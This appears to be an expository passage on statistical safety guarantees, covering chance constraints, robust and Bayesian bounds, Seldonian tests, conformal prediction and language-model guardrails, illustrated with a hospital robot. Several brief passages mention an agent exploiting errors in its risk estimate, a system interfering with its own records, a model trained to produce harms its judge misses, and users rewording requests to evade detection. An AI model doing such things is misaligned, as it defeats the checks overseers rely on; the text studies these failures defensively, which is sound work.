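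A promise of safety can change how the people it protects behave. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed the path of a real vehicle 20 times. The vehicle chose between full and half speed at random, using a game theory model in which a small chance of not yielding discourages people from always going first. The pedestrians went first in 57% of conflicts. The passenger in charge of safety made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing the stop on purpose and would have been less aggressive without it. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s and the pedestrians had to take very small steps, so the 57% may not apply to ordinary streets.

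Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle can avoid getting stuck by threatening a small risk of collision, or a larger risk of entering someone's personal space. The hospital robot's rule forbids entering personal space, so the robot would have to deliberately keep some risk of breaking it. That is hard to justify if the rule exists to protect patients.

A simulator may not model people's reactions at all. According to *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA do not respond to a vehicle's speed, acceleration or distance. A risk estimate from such a simulator can be too high or too low, depending on how real people would react.

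Designers could measure people's behaviour again after each change to the robot, but the new data would lead to a new plan, which people would respond to differently. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and address it in small steps. They start with a radius around each person's predicted path that is large enough to be safe, such as 2 m. They run the plan, measure how far people actually stray, and calculate a smaller radius. Before changing the plan, they add the most that the change could shift anyone's path. If the calculated radius is 0.8 m and the change could shift people by at most 0.2 m, the new plan uses 1.0 m.

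This requires a known limit on how strongly people respond, and it assumes that a small change in the plan causes only a small change in the paths they take. That assumption may fail when a pedestrian is deciding whether to step out, because a slight drop in the planned speed can lead them to cross instead of wait. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) proposes a similar cycle of measuring and replanning and derives conditions under which it converges.

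### Planning for a set of distributions

Instead of trusting one distribution, designers can choose an ambiguity set, a set of distributions that might each be the true one, and require the bound to hold for all of them. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) states the condition in this form, adapted here to the notation for the robot:

inf Pr_P(g(x, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, over every distribution P in the set.

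The symbol inf stands for the lowest value over the set, so the rule must hold with probability at least 1 − ε even under the worst distribution.

Suppose the designers know only that the sway W has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Let k be the room to spare, x − 1. As with the convex approximations for a single action, the proof replaces the score of 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise with a curve that is never lower. Here the curve is a parabola, (W + t)²/(k + t)², where t is any positive number. It is at least 1 whenever W is k or more, so its average is at least the probability of a breach:

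Pr(W ≥ k) ≤ (σ² + t²)/(k + t)².

The right side is smallest when t = σ²/k, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

Pr(W ≥ k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²).

This bound is at most ε when k is at least σ√((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 1%, the robot needs 9.95 standard deviations of room instead of 2.33, which increases its planned distance from 1.70 m to 3.98 m. For ε = 0.1%, the planned distance is 10.48 m.

No smaller distance works for every distribution with this mean and standard deviation. In the worst case, 99% of people sway 3 cm away from the robot and 1% lurch 2.98 m towards it. Few people move like that, so designers can reasonably rule out this distribution. If they know the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, a similar inequality reduces the distance needed for a 1% risk to 2.41 m. Cantelli's inequality still requires the correct standard deviation. If σ is 0.45 m, the risk at 3.98 m could be as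 high as 2.2%.

Another kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution close to a reference distribution. Designers often measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Programming with Wasserstein Metric* (2021) describes as the minimum cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. For example, moving 1% of the probability by 1 m has a cost of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 m. A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a chosen radius θ of the reference. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) points out that a radius of zero gives the ordinary chance constraint.

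For the corridor, we can imagine an opponent who wants to cause breaches and can move probability at a total cost of θ. The cheapest way is to take the largest sways that are still safe and push them just past the limit. The planned distance is large enough if the opponent can't afford to raise the total probability of a breach above ε. At a 1% bound, once the radius is more than a few millimetres, the smallest such distance is very nearly

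1.80 m + θ/ε.

The 1.80 m is the distance the bent-line approximation gave for a single action. Each centimetre of radius then adds a metre to the planned distance, and would add 10 m at a 0.1% bound.

| What the designers assume about sway | Planned distance at 1% |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation of 0.3 m | 1.70 m |
| Bell curve, standard deviation of at most 0.45 m | 2.05 m |
| Symmetric with one peak, standard deviation of 0.3 m | 2.41 m |
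| Within 1 cm of the first bell curve | 2.80 m |
| Any shape, standard deviation of 0.3 m | 3.98 m |
| Within 12 cm of the first bell curve | 13.8 m |

A radius of 12 cm is just enough for the ball to include the bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.45 m. But that ball also includes a distribution in which 1% of people lurch about 12 m, so the robot would need far more room than a corridor has. If the designers are worried about a larger standard deviation, widening the bell curve directly requires much less extra room. A small Wasserstein ball is more useful when they trust the model overall but can't say exactly how it might be wrong.

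A Wasserstein ball can also make the problem harder to solve. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Shen and Jiang, 2021) shows that certain constraints stay convex if the reference distribution is normal or, in other cases, log-concave. For more general reference distributions, the solver may need mixed-integer programming. Designers can also centre the ball on recorded data, which *Consistency of Distributionally Robust Risk- and Chance-Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2020) justifies theoretically when the amount of data grows without limit.

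### Plans with uncertain transition probabilities

Designers can also use sets in tasks with many steps. An ordinary MDP requires an exact probability for each transition, but the hospital may know only that a corridor is clear between 70% and 90% of the time. A robust MDP allows a set of possible transition probabilities for each action. An interval MDP is a simple version that gives each probability a lower and upper limit.

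| State of the corridor | Best estimate | Allowed range | Worst case | Risk from there on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 70–90% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Busy | 15% | 10–25% | 20% | 2% |
| Blocked | 5% | 0–10% | 10% | 5% |

To find the worst case, the planner first assigns each state the lower limit of its probability. These limits add up to 80%. It then assigns the remaining 20% to the riskiest states first, without exceeding their upper limits. The worst-case risk is 0.97%, compared with 0.63% for the best estimates, so the plan still meets a 1% bound. If the upper limit for a blocked corridor were 12%, the worst-case risk would be 1.03% and the plan would exceed the bound.

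For a longer task, the planner starts at the end and works backwards. The lowest worst-case risk from state s is

V(s) = minₐ max_T Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the robot chooses the action a and an imagined opponent then chooses the transition probabilities T from the set.

This method can be too cautious because the opponent chooses separately in each state. Suppose all the visitors are either in the corridor or on the ward, and the robot faces a risk of 0.9% where they are and 0.1% where they aren't. The total is about 1% either way, but the calculation puts the visitors in both places and gives 1.8%. Planners often accept the extra caution because linking the choices generally makes the problem much harder to solve. Wide intervals also don't protect against an event the designers left out, because the upper limit on a missing transition is zero.

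### Averaging over models

Designers may also have some idea of how likely each model is. Suppose they think that the standard deviation of sway is 0.3 m with a probability of 90% and 0.6 m with a probability of 10%. At 1.70 m, the risk is 1% in the first case and 12.2% in the second, so the average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12.2% = 2.1%.

To bring the average down to 1%, the robot needs a planned distance of 1.85 m.

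| Approach | Planned distance | Risk if the standard deviation is 0.3 m | Risk if it is 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model (0.3 m) | 1.70 m | 1% | 12.2% |
| Weighted mixture | 1.85 m | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Set containing both | 2.40 m | Below 0.001% | 1% |

The meaning of the average depends on the source of the uncertainty. If 10% of the people in the corridor are unsteady, about 1% of all encounters at 1.85 m will end in a breach, although unsteady people face a much higher risk than others. If instead the designers don't know which standard deviation applies to everyone, the hospital's breach rate will be either 0.2% or 7.9%, not the average, as with the two readings of the consent rule.

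A mixture can adapt to evidence because Bayes' rule raises the weight of models that predicted the observations well. A sway of 0.9 m is about 15 times as likely under the wider bell curve as under the narrower one, so seeing one raises the wider curve's weight from 10% to 62%. The average risk at 1.70 m then rises from 2.1% to about 8%.

### A cautious bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, combine weights with worst-case reasoning. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can underestimate the harm when the correct member is in the minority. The highest predicted risk is never below the correct one, so an action is safe enough if even the most worried member puts its risk within the limit.

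Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts. It then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. At 1.70 m, the products are 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% for the narrower bell curve and 0.1 × 12.2% = 1.2% for the wider one. The robot therefore uses the wider curve's 12.2% and keeps a greater distance.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from the same distribution, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. But the theorem does not give the number of observations needed. If the weights were 95% and 5%, the products would be 0.95% and 0.61%, so the robot would use the estimate of 1% even if the wider curve were correct.

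Their other main result does not require independent observations. The robot ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

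Suppose the wider bell curve is correct and starts with a weight of 10%. For a confidence level of 95%, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. The proof uses the reciprocal of the curve's weight. This reciprocal starts at 10 and, under Bayes' rule, does not grow on average. For the weight to fall to 0.5%, the reciprocal must reach 200, which is 20 times its starting value. A positive number that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing that much.

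Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a starting weight above zero. The second also requires designers to know a lower limit for that weight, because α depends on it. The records must be reliable too. The theory that the robot touches few people and the theory that its sensor records few touches make the same predictions until the sensor fails. After that, the recorded data fit the theory about the records better. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating interference with the records as a harm in itself, so that the system tries to avoid it from the start.

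The method was tested in a simulated game with ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An option's average reward was the number of features it shared with a hidden list. If a reward exceeded a threshold, an explosion ended the game, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocked any option whose estimated risk of explosion was above a limit. Each version of the guardrail was run for 10,000 games of up to 25 turns.

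When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, which prevented most explosions but left little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the weighted average. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a confidence level of 95% would require an α below about 0.005%.

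Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per turn. If every turn carried that risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 turns would be 93%.

Bengio and colleagues left several problems open, including how to compute the weights for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a predictor, Scientist AI, that could serve as such a guardrail. It estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

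The new guardrail blocks an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, by more than a set amount compared with giving no answer. Doubling a small probability adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, whether the probability rises from 1% to 2% or from 0.001% to 0.002%. When harm is unlikely, the guardrail therefore limits the relative increase in its probability, whereas a chance constraint limits the probability itself.

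The 2026 paper's main theorem gives an upper bound of C × R on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The argument that both are small relies on assumptions about training, not on measurements of a working system.

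The theorem also measures danger by the predictor's ideal beliefs given its data, which may be wrong. Whether those beliefs account for the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### Harms that no model describes

A single model allows the shortest distance but offers no protection if it is wrong. A weighted mixture of models keeps the average risk within the bound, provided the weights are right, but it can leave a high risk under an unlikely model. A set of models protects people under every model in it, but one implausible model can make the robot useless. The cautious Bayesian bound uses the weights to decide which models stay in the set.

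All of these approaches can fail if the true distribution is not on the list. Suppose sway follows the heavier-tailed distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, but the list contains only the two bell curves. With more data, nearly all the weight moves to the narrower curve, because it fits better than the wider one. At 1.93 m, the robot therefore becomes increasingly certain that the risk is 0.1%, when it is actually 0.64%.

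Designers can include hypotheses that leave some details unspecified, just as Cantelli's inequality does not assume a particular shape for the distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that learns with such hypotheses and chooses the action with the best worst-case average. The agent's worst-case losses were smaller than those of standard learning agents, but so far the method handles only one-step problems with a finite number of outcomes.

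A hypothesis that does not specify the shape of sway still covers only sway. If the robot carries an infection from one ward to another, it could make patients ill even while keeping its distance from everyone, and widening the range of possible sways would not reveal the danger. Someone has to think of infection before it can appear in a rule or a model.

The hospital can reserve part of the allowed risk for unforeseen harms. If it reserves half of a 1% bound, the planned distance rises from 1.70 m to 1.77 m. But the hospital has no data for choosing the size of the reserve, and the extra 7 cm does nothing to stop an infection.

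## Establishing a bound from data

A hospital that doubts its assumptions about sway can record how people move around the robot. But a limited record may happen to include people who are steadier than usual, which would make a risky planned distance look safe.

### Two different probabilities

A guarantee based on data therefore needs two numbers. The first, the risk bound ε, limits how often the robot breaks the rule under a given policy. The second, δ, limits the probability that the data lead designers to a policy whose true risk exceeds ε. Thomas and colleagues explain that risk is a property of the policy, regardless of the data collected, whereas δ describes the procedure that turns data into a policy.

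Suppose 100 hospitals each collect their own data and choose a planned distance by the same procedure, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%. On average, at least 95 of them end up with a risk of at most 1% per pass. The guarantee doesn't limit the risk in the others, so in the worst case, a person who meets a robot from a randomly chosen hospital faces a risk of 95% × 1% + 5% × 100%, or almost 6%.

Designers who ignore δ can end up with a δ of 50%. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) shows this for a planner that estimates an average from data and uses it directly in the margin formula. The estimate is too low half of the time, which makes the margin too small. More data reduces the excess risk but leaves δ at 50%. If the hospital knows the standard deviation of sway and estimates only the average, from 100 passes,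 the true risk exceeds 1.5% in about one case in twenty when the nominal risk is 1%.

Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour widen the margin enough to cover likely errors in the estimated average and spread. Suppose the hospital estimates an average sway of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A simple version of this correction, which still assumes a bell curve, gives a planned distance at 95% confidence of 1.87 m if the estimates come from 100 passes and 1.71 m if they come from 10,000.

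### How a Seldonian algorithm works

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Asimov's *Foundation*, limit δ without assuming a known distribution. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, described a version with four steps:

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to pick one candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test.
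3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's risk that holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
4. If this limit is within the bound, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose the hospital has recorded 1,000 sways. It uses 400 to choose a planned distance and 600 to test it, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%. The test allows at most one breach in the 600 sways. A distance with a true risk of exactly 1% would pass less than 2% of the time. Allowing two breaches would raise that to about 6%, which is more than δ. A distance of 1.70 m, which is just safe enough under the bell curve, would nearly always fail the test. A distance of 1.90 m would pass about 80% of the time, and 2.00 m about 97%, so a good candidate leaves some room beyond 1.70 m.

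As with CC-VPSTO's plans, the final test needs data that the search has not used. Designers lose the test's protection if they keep trying new candidates on the same 600 passes until one succeeds. If ten candidates each have a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted, and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one is about 40%.

The method for calculating the upper limit also matters. Thomas and colleagues use concentration bounds, which limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. One of them, Hoeffding's inequality, works for any quantity with a known range, but it sets the limit much higher than necessary when breaches are rare. To show a breach rate below 1% at 95% confidence, it requires 14,979 passes without a breach, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes requires 299. Their other main tool, Student's t-test, can set the limit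 too low because it estimates uncertainty from the variation in the sample. If there are no breaches, it gives an upper limit of zero however small the sample is.

Returning "no solution found" counts as safe in the mathematics, but the hospital still has to do something. If it goes back to an old policy, the guarantee doesn't cover that policy.

The probability that an approved policy is unsafe can be much higher than δ. Suppose that δ is 5%, and that 90% of the candidates a designer submits have a risk just above the bound and pass 5% of the time. The other 10% are safe and pass half of the time. Then 4.5% of all candidates are unsafe and pass, and 5% are safe and pass, so about 47% of the approved policies are unsafe. To decide how far to trust an approved robot, a hospital also needs to know how good its designers' candidates usually are.

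### Experiments with grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, on average. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. This probability isn't exact because the Seldonian versions rely on reasonable approximations.

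In a related task, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade point average would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five definitions. Two other methods designed for fairness each violated at least one of them.

The third experiment was closer to a robot's choice of policy. In a detailed simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes, the algorithms used past data to adjust the rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm changed the treatment only when the data supported the change with enough confidence, which took one to five months of data, and it never made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials. The true failure rate could still be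 as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence.

This constraint compares each new treatment with the existing one. A hospital that applied it to the robot would learn that a new policy is probably no more dangerous than the old one, which is weaker than learning that the risk is below 1%.

### High-confidence constraints in language-model training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same steps to language models, which developers often train on human comparisons of pairs of answers. Chittepu and colleagues use such comparisons to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score, plus a safety margin, below a limit. Afterwards, they calculate an upper bound on the average harm score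 from prompts they set aside, and release the model only if this bound is below the limit.

They ran the procedure 30 times on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ at 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. This is just enough to support the guarantee, because zero failures in 30 trials implies a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence. In another experiment, they tried their method once at each of five harm limits, and it met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no final test, failed the two strictest.

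The extra caution did not make the answers less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged them less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%.

The guarantee covers the average harm score, not the probability of a harmful answer. If 95% of answers score −5 and 5% score +50, the average is −2.25, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer in twenty is very harmful. Developers could get a chance constraint by scoring each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, but they would then need an exact calculation instead of the t-test that Chittepu and colleagues use. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but Chittepu and colleagues note that people may reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

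### How many encounters a test needs

The hospital can also test a finished robot by running it and counting breaches. As in the scenario approach, N independent encounters without a breach give 95% confidence that the breach probability is at most ε if (1 − ε)^N is at most 5%. This takes roughly 3/ε encounters, or 4.74/ε if one breach occurs.

| Breach rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no breach | Encounters needed with one breach | Time for five robots with no breach |
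|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 3 days |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,486 | 60 days |
| 0.00014% | 2.2 million | 3.5 million | 60 years |

The 0.05% is each encounter's share of a 1% daily bound, and the 0.00014% is its share of a 1% yearly bound. Five robots with a combined 100 encounters a day can test the daily share in two months, but the yearly share is too small for anyone to test by counting breaches.

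A robot also has to be much safer than the bound requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true breach rate is 0.03%, below the bound of 0.05%, it has only a 17% chance of completing 5,990 encounters without a breach. For a 90% chance, its rate must be about 0.0018% or lower. The hospital can reduce the chance of rejecting a good robot by running a longer test that allows a few breaches, but it has to fix the length of the test and the number of breaches allowed in advance.

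The encounters must be independent, and a sensor fault that lasts all day violates this. The hospital can avoid this problem by counting whole days instead, because encounters within a day can then depend on each other in any way. If one robot completes 299 independent days without a breach, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of days include one. At twenty encounters a day, that is 5,980 encounters, almost the same amount of driving as before.

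Simulation can supply millions of encounters, but it measures the breach rate only in the simulated hospital. To apply a rate of 0.0001% to the real one, designers would have to show that the simulator is accurate to about that level, which takes as much real data as the original test. Simulation is more useful for choosing a candidate policy and finding faults before the real test starts.

It can also help if a breach requires a more common event first. Suppose the robot breaks the rule only when someone stumbles towards it, and hospital records of 10,000 passes include 11 stumbles. At 97.5% confidence, stumbles happen on fewer than 0.2% of passes. If the robot avoids a breach in 13 out of 13 independent stumbles, it fails in fewer than 25% of them, also at 97.5% confidence. The breach rate is therefore below 0.05% at 95% confidence. The 13 stumbles can be staged, or simulated if the simulator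 reproduces stumbles and the robot's sensors and brakes well enough. This bound covers only breaches caused by stumbles and assumes that people stumble as often around the robot as they did in the records.

### A margin from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin. The hospital sets aside some recorded passes, called the calibration set, that it did not use to build the predictor. For each pass, it measures the greatest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions at any moment. It sorts these K errors from smallest to largest and, for a risk bound of ε, takes the one in position (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot adds this value, a quantile of the past errors, to the required metre as its safety margin.

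With 99 errors and a 1% bound, the position is 99, so the margin is the largest error. The proof requires the passes to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new pass is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100 passes, so the chance that its error is the largest is 1%. The bound holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the predictor is inaccurate, although a poor predictor leads to a wide margin. Each error is the largest over a whole pass, so the margin covers every moment of the pass.

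The hospital needs only 99 passes, compared with 299 in the direct test, because the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets it might have collected. The true risk may be higher for the one set it has. Binny gives a formula for this that separates ε from δ. With 99 errors, the true risk exceeds 1% for 37% of calibration sets and 3% for 5% of them. With 999 errors, it exceeds 1.6% for 5% of them. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that the true risk is at most 1% and uses the largest error as its margin, it again needs 299 passes.

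Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler correction based on Hoeffding's inequality. In their main experiment, they had to aim for 6.1% to establish a 10% bound with 95% confidence from 1,000 recorded paths. For a 1% bound, this correction would produce no margin until the hospital had about 15,000 paths.

### When new passes differ from old ones

Exchangeability fails if people respond to the robot's policy and the policy changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They wanted the pedestrian's path to stay within the predicted region at least 90% of the time. When they calculated the margin once, from a pedestrian who ignored the car, the path almost never stayed within the region. They also tried recalculating the margin after each change of plan, without allowing for the pedestrian's response to the next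 change. This failed badly in the early rounds too, but recovered later. Leaving the region did not necessarily mean a collision, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

Their own method kept to the 90% target throughout. It requires a number κ (kappa) that limits how strongly people respond. If shrinking the margin by 10 cm can shift anyone's path by at most 5 cm, κ is 0.5. The new margin r must cover the measured error q plus the effect of the change from the old margin:

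r = q + κ(r_old − r), which gives r = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ).

If the old margin is 2 m, the measured error is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5, the new margin is 1.2 m.

The problem does not always show up in practice. In a test with six simulated quadcopters, every method avoided collisions in all the recorded runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour. Their method reduced the margin from 8 m to about 1 m, compared with 1.31 m for a margin calculated once. They used a κ of 0.6, but their proof that the margin settles requires a κ below one-third, so it does not guarantee the stable margin they observed.

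Binny's similar method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods in simulations with two and three agents. Its guarantee applies only to the stable behaviour the process eventually reaches, so it doesn't protect people who meet the robot before then.

The surroundings can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, for example when visiting hours begin. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after each error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each one that doesn't. In the long run, this keeps the share of errors outside the margin near the target, even if people's behaviour changes. But Rahaman points out that this guarantee covers only the average over time. If a robot has 7,300 encounters a year and a 1% target, 73 errors can exceed the margin, and the guarantee would still hold if all 73 happened within the same four days.

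Rahaman instead proposes measuring an indicator of current conditions, such as how crowded the area is. A generative model trained on data from various conditions then produces artificial paths for those conditions. The planner calculates its margin from these paths and adds an allowance because they may differ from real ones. In a crowd simulator, the method kept its safety guarantee under several kinds of change, while a margin based on fixed data led to more violations.

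The size of the allowance depends on how different the real paths could be. If the probability of any event could differ by up to half a percentage point, the planner has to aim for a risk of 0.5% to keep the real risk within 1%. If it could differ by a full point or more, no finite margin can guarantee 1%. A strict bound can therefore be guaranteed only if the surroundings change very little or designers know what kind of change to expect.

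### Chance constraints on a language model's answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, limits the probability that an answer the user sees is a hallucination, meaning a fluent but false statement:

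Pr(answer is false | system gives an answer) ≤ ε.

This is a conditional bound, like the bound on breaches per entry for the hospital's room rule. For each question, the system generates answers one at a time and has an automatic judge check them. After n answers, it calculates the share judged false and a margin of error,

r_n = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n).

If the share plus the margin is at most ε, the system generates one more answer and gives it to the user. If the share minus the margin is above ε, it refuses to answer. It also refuses if it reaches a maximum number of answers without a decision. The margin is wider than in a fixed-length test because the system checks after every answer whether it can stop.

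Mohandas tested this with LLaMA-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, with ε set to 40%, a confidence level of 95% and a limit of 40 answers per question. The hard questions included some that nobody could answer, such as those about future events.

| Questions | Answered | Refused | Average number of answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

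None of the answers given to users was judged false. Two simpler methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on agreement among its answers, accepted nearly every question and gave many false answers to the hard ones.

But the reported averages don't fit the formula. With a 40% bound, the system needs at least 17 answers, none of them false, before it can accept a question, and at least seven before it can refuse one based on the evidence. The averages for easy and hard questions are below these minimums, so the experiment can't have followed the published rule exactly, and its results do not confirm the 95% guarantee.

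A limit of 40% is also far too loose for most ethical rules. With at most 40 answers, the formula can't give a bound below about 26%. A 1% bound would require about 32,300 answers to a single question, none of them false.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All these methods need someone or something to decide which outcomes are breaches. Mohandas acknowledges that the automatic judge may be wrong, and the stated bound applies only to the judge's labels. Suppose the judge correctly marks 30% of the answers to a question as false but misses a third of the false ones. The true rate is then 45%, above the 40% limit, even though the system has followed its rule.

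In general, if the true breach rate is p, the judge detects a share s of the breaches, and it wrongly reports a share f of the other cases, the reported rate is

p·s + (1 − p)·f.

For the hospital robot, the judge might be software that reviews camera recordings. If it detects 80% of breaches and never gives a false alarm, a true rate of 0.05% appears as 0.04%. The hospital then needs 7,488 encounters with no reported breach instead of 5,990. If the software instead flags 1% of harmless encounters as breaches, it will report about 60 breaches in 5,990 encounters even if there were none. Staff can review those 60 recordings, but the review won't find the breaches the software missed.

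The hospital can stage breaches to find out how many the software misses. If the software detects 14 out of 14, its detection rate is above 80% at 95% confidence, provided that staged breaches are as easy to detect as real ones.

A larger problem arises when the same judge is used to both train and test a system. Training rewards answers the judge scores as safe, including harmful answers it misses, so the trained system may produce more of them. Testing on new prompts does not reveal this if the judge stays the same. Chittepu and colleagues used the same model to score harm in training and in the safety test. Their comparison using GPT-4 is a partly independent check, but it has no statistical guarantee.

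People make mistakes too, and some of their disagreements have no correct answer. If two nurses disagree on 2% of visits about whether the robot had valid consent, the hospital can't establish a breach rate of 0.05% until it decides whose judgement counts or writes a more precise rule.

### Rules learned from examples

The rule itself may also come from data. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model's choice of words as a constrained MDP and learns the constraints, because they depend too much on context to write out by hand. Learning the rule adds another source of error, since the system can follow the learned rule perfectly and still do what people meant to forbid.

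*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) addresses this for robots that learn from demonstrations. The method assumes that the demonstrator takes nearly the best path the rules allow. If a nurse steers the robot on a detour, the software looks for forbidden areas that would explain it. Usually many would, because a detour reveals where the forbidden area begins but may not show how far it extends on the other side.

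Their software finds all rules of a given form that fit the demonstrations, gives each a probability, and plans a path that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. As the robot moves, it gathers more evidence about the rules, updates the probabilities and plans again. In tests with a robot arm and a quadcopter, this was safer and more efficient than the alternatives. The method could be hard to use for an ethical rule, because a robot that learned where the rule applies by breaking it would already have done harm, so it would have to ask someone instead.

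Suppose the demonstrations show only that the required distance from people is between 1.0 m and 1.5 m, and the designers consider every value in that range equally likely. If people didn't sway, a robot that kept a distance of 1.45 m would have a 90% probability of following the rule. But this is the same kind of uncertainty as in the consent rule with two readings. If the required distance is 1.5 m, the robot breaks the rule every time it passes someone, and counting breaches of the learned rule will not reveal this.

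Each source of error also lowers the overall confidence that can be guaranteed. If the hospital has 95% confidence in each of the measured breach rate, the judge's detection rate and the learned rule, Boole's inequality guarantees only 85% confidence that all three are right. To keep 95% overall, the hospital could set δ to 1.67% for each. If the judge detects 80% of breaches, testing whether the breach rate is at most 0.05% would then take about 10,200 encounters without a reported breach.

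## Whether a small risk of breach is morally permitted, and who sets the bound

With enough data, a hospital can establish that its robot breaks the one-metre rule on at most 1% of passes. Whether 1% is acceptable is a moral question that more data can't answer. Philosophers have debated whether a small risk of breach is acceptable mainly for absolute constraints, such as a ban on killing an innocent person even to save several others. Such constraints belong to deontology, a family of moral theories in which some kinds of act are wrong however much good they do.

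### The threshold view

The philosophical counterpart of a chance constraint is the threshold view, which holds that an act is permissible only if its probability of violating an absolute constraint is below some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives 0.1% as a possible threshold for the risk of killing an innocent person, and adds that different constraints could have different thresholds.

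Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, compares this view with two alternatives. One forbids any act that might violate the constraint. Almost any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten, so a ban on risking a broken promise would forbid almost everything. The other forbids only acts that are certain to violate the constraint, which would hardly ever apply because almost nothing is certain. Huemer's example is an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. A court that requires certainty of guilt can never convict anyone, and a court system that requires less will sometimes punish an innocent person.

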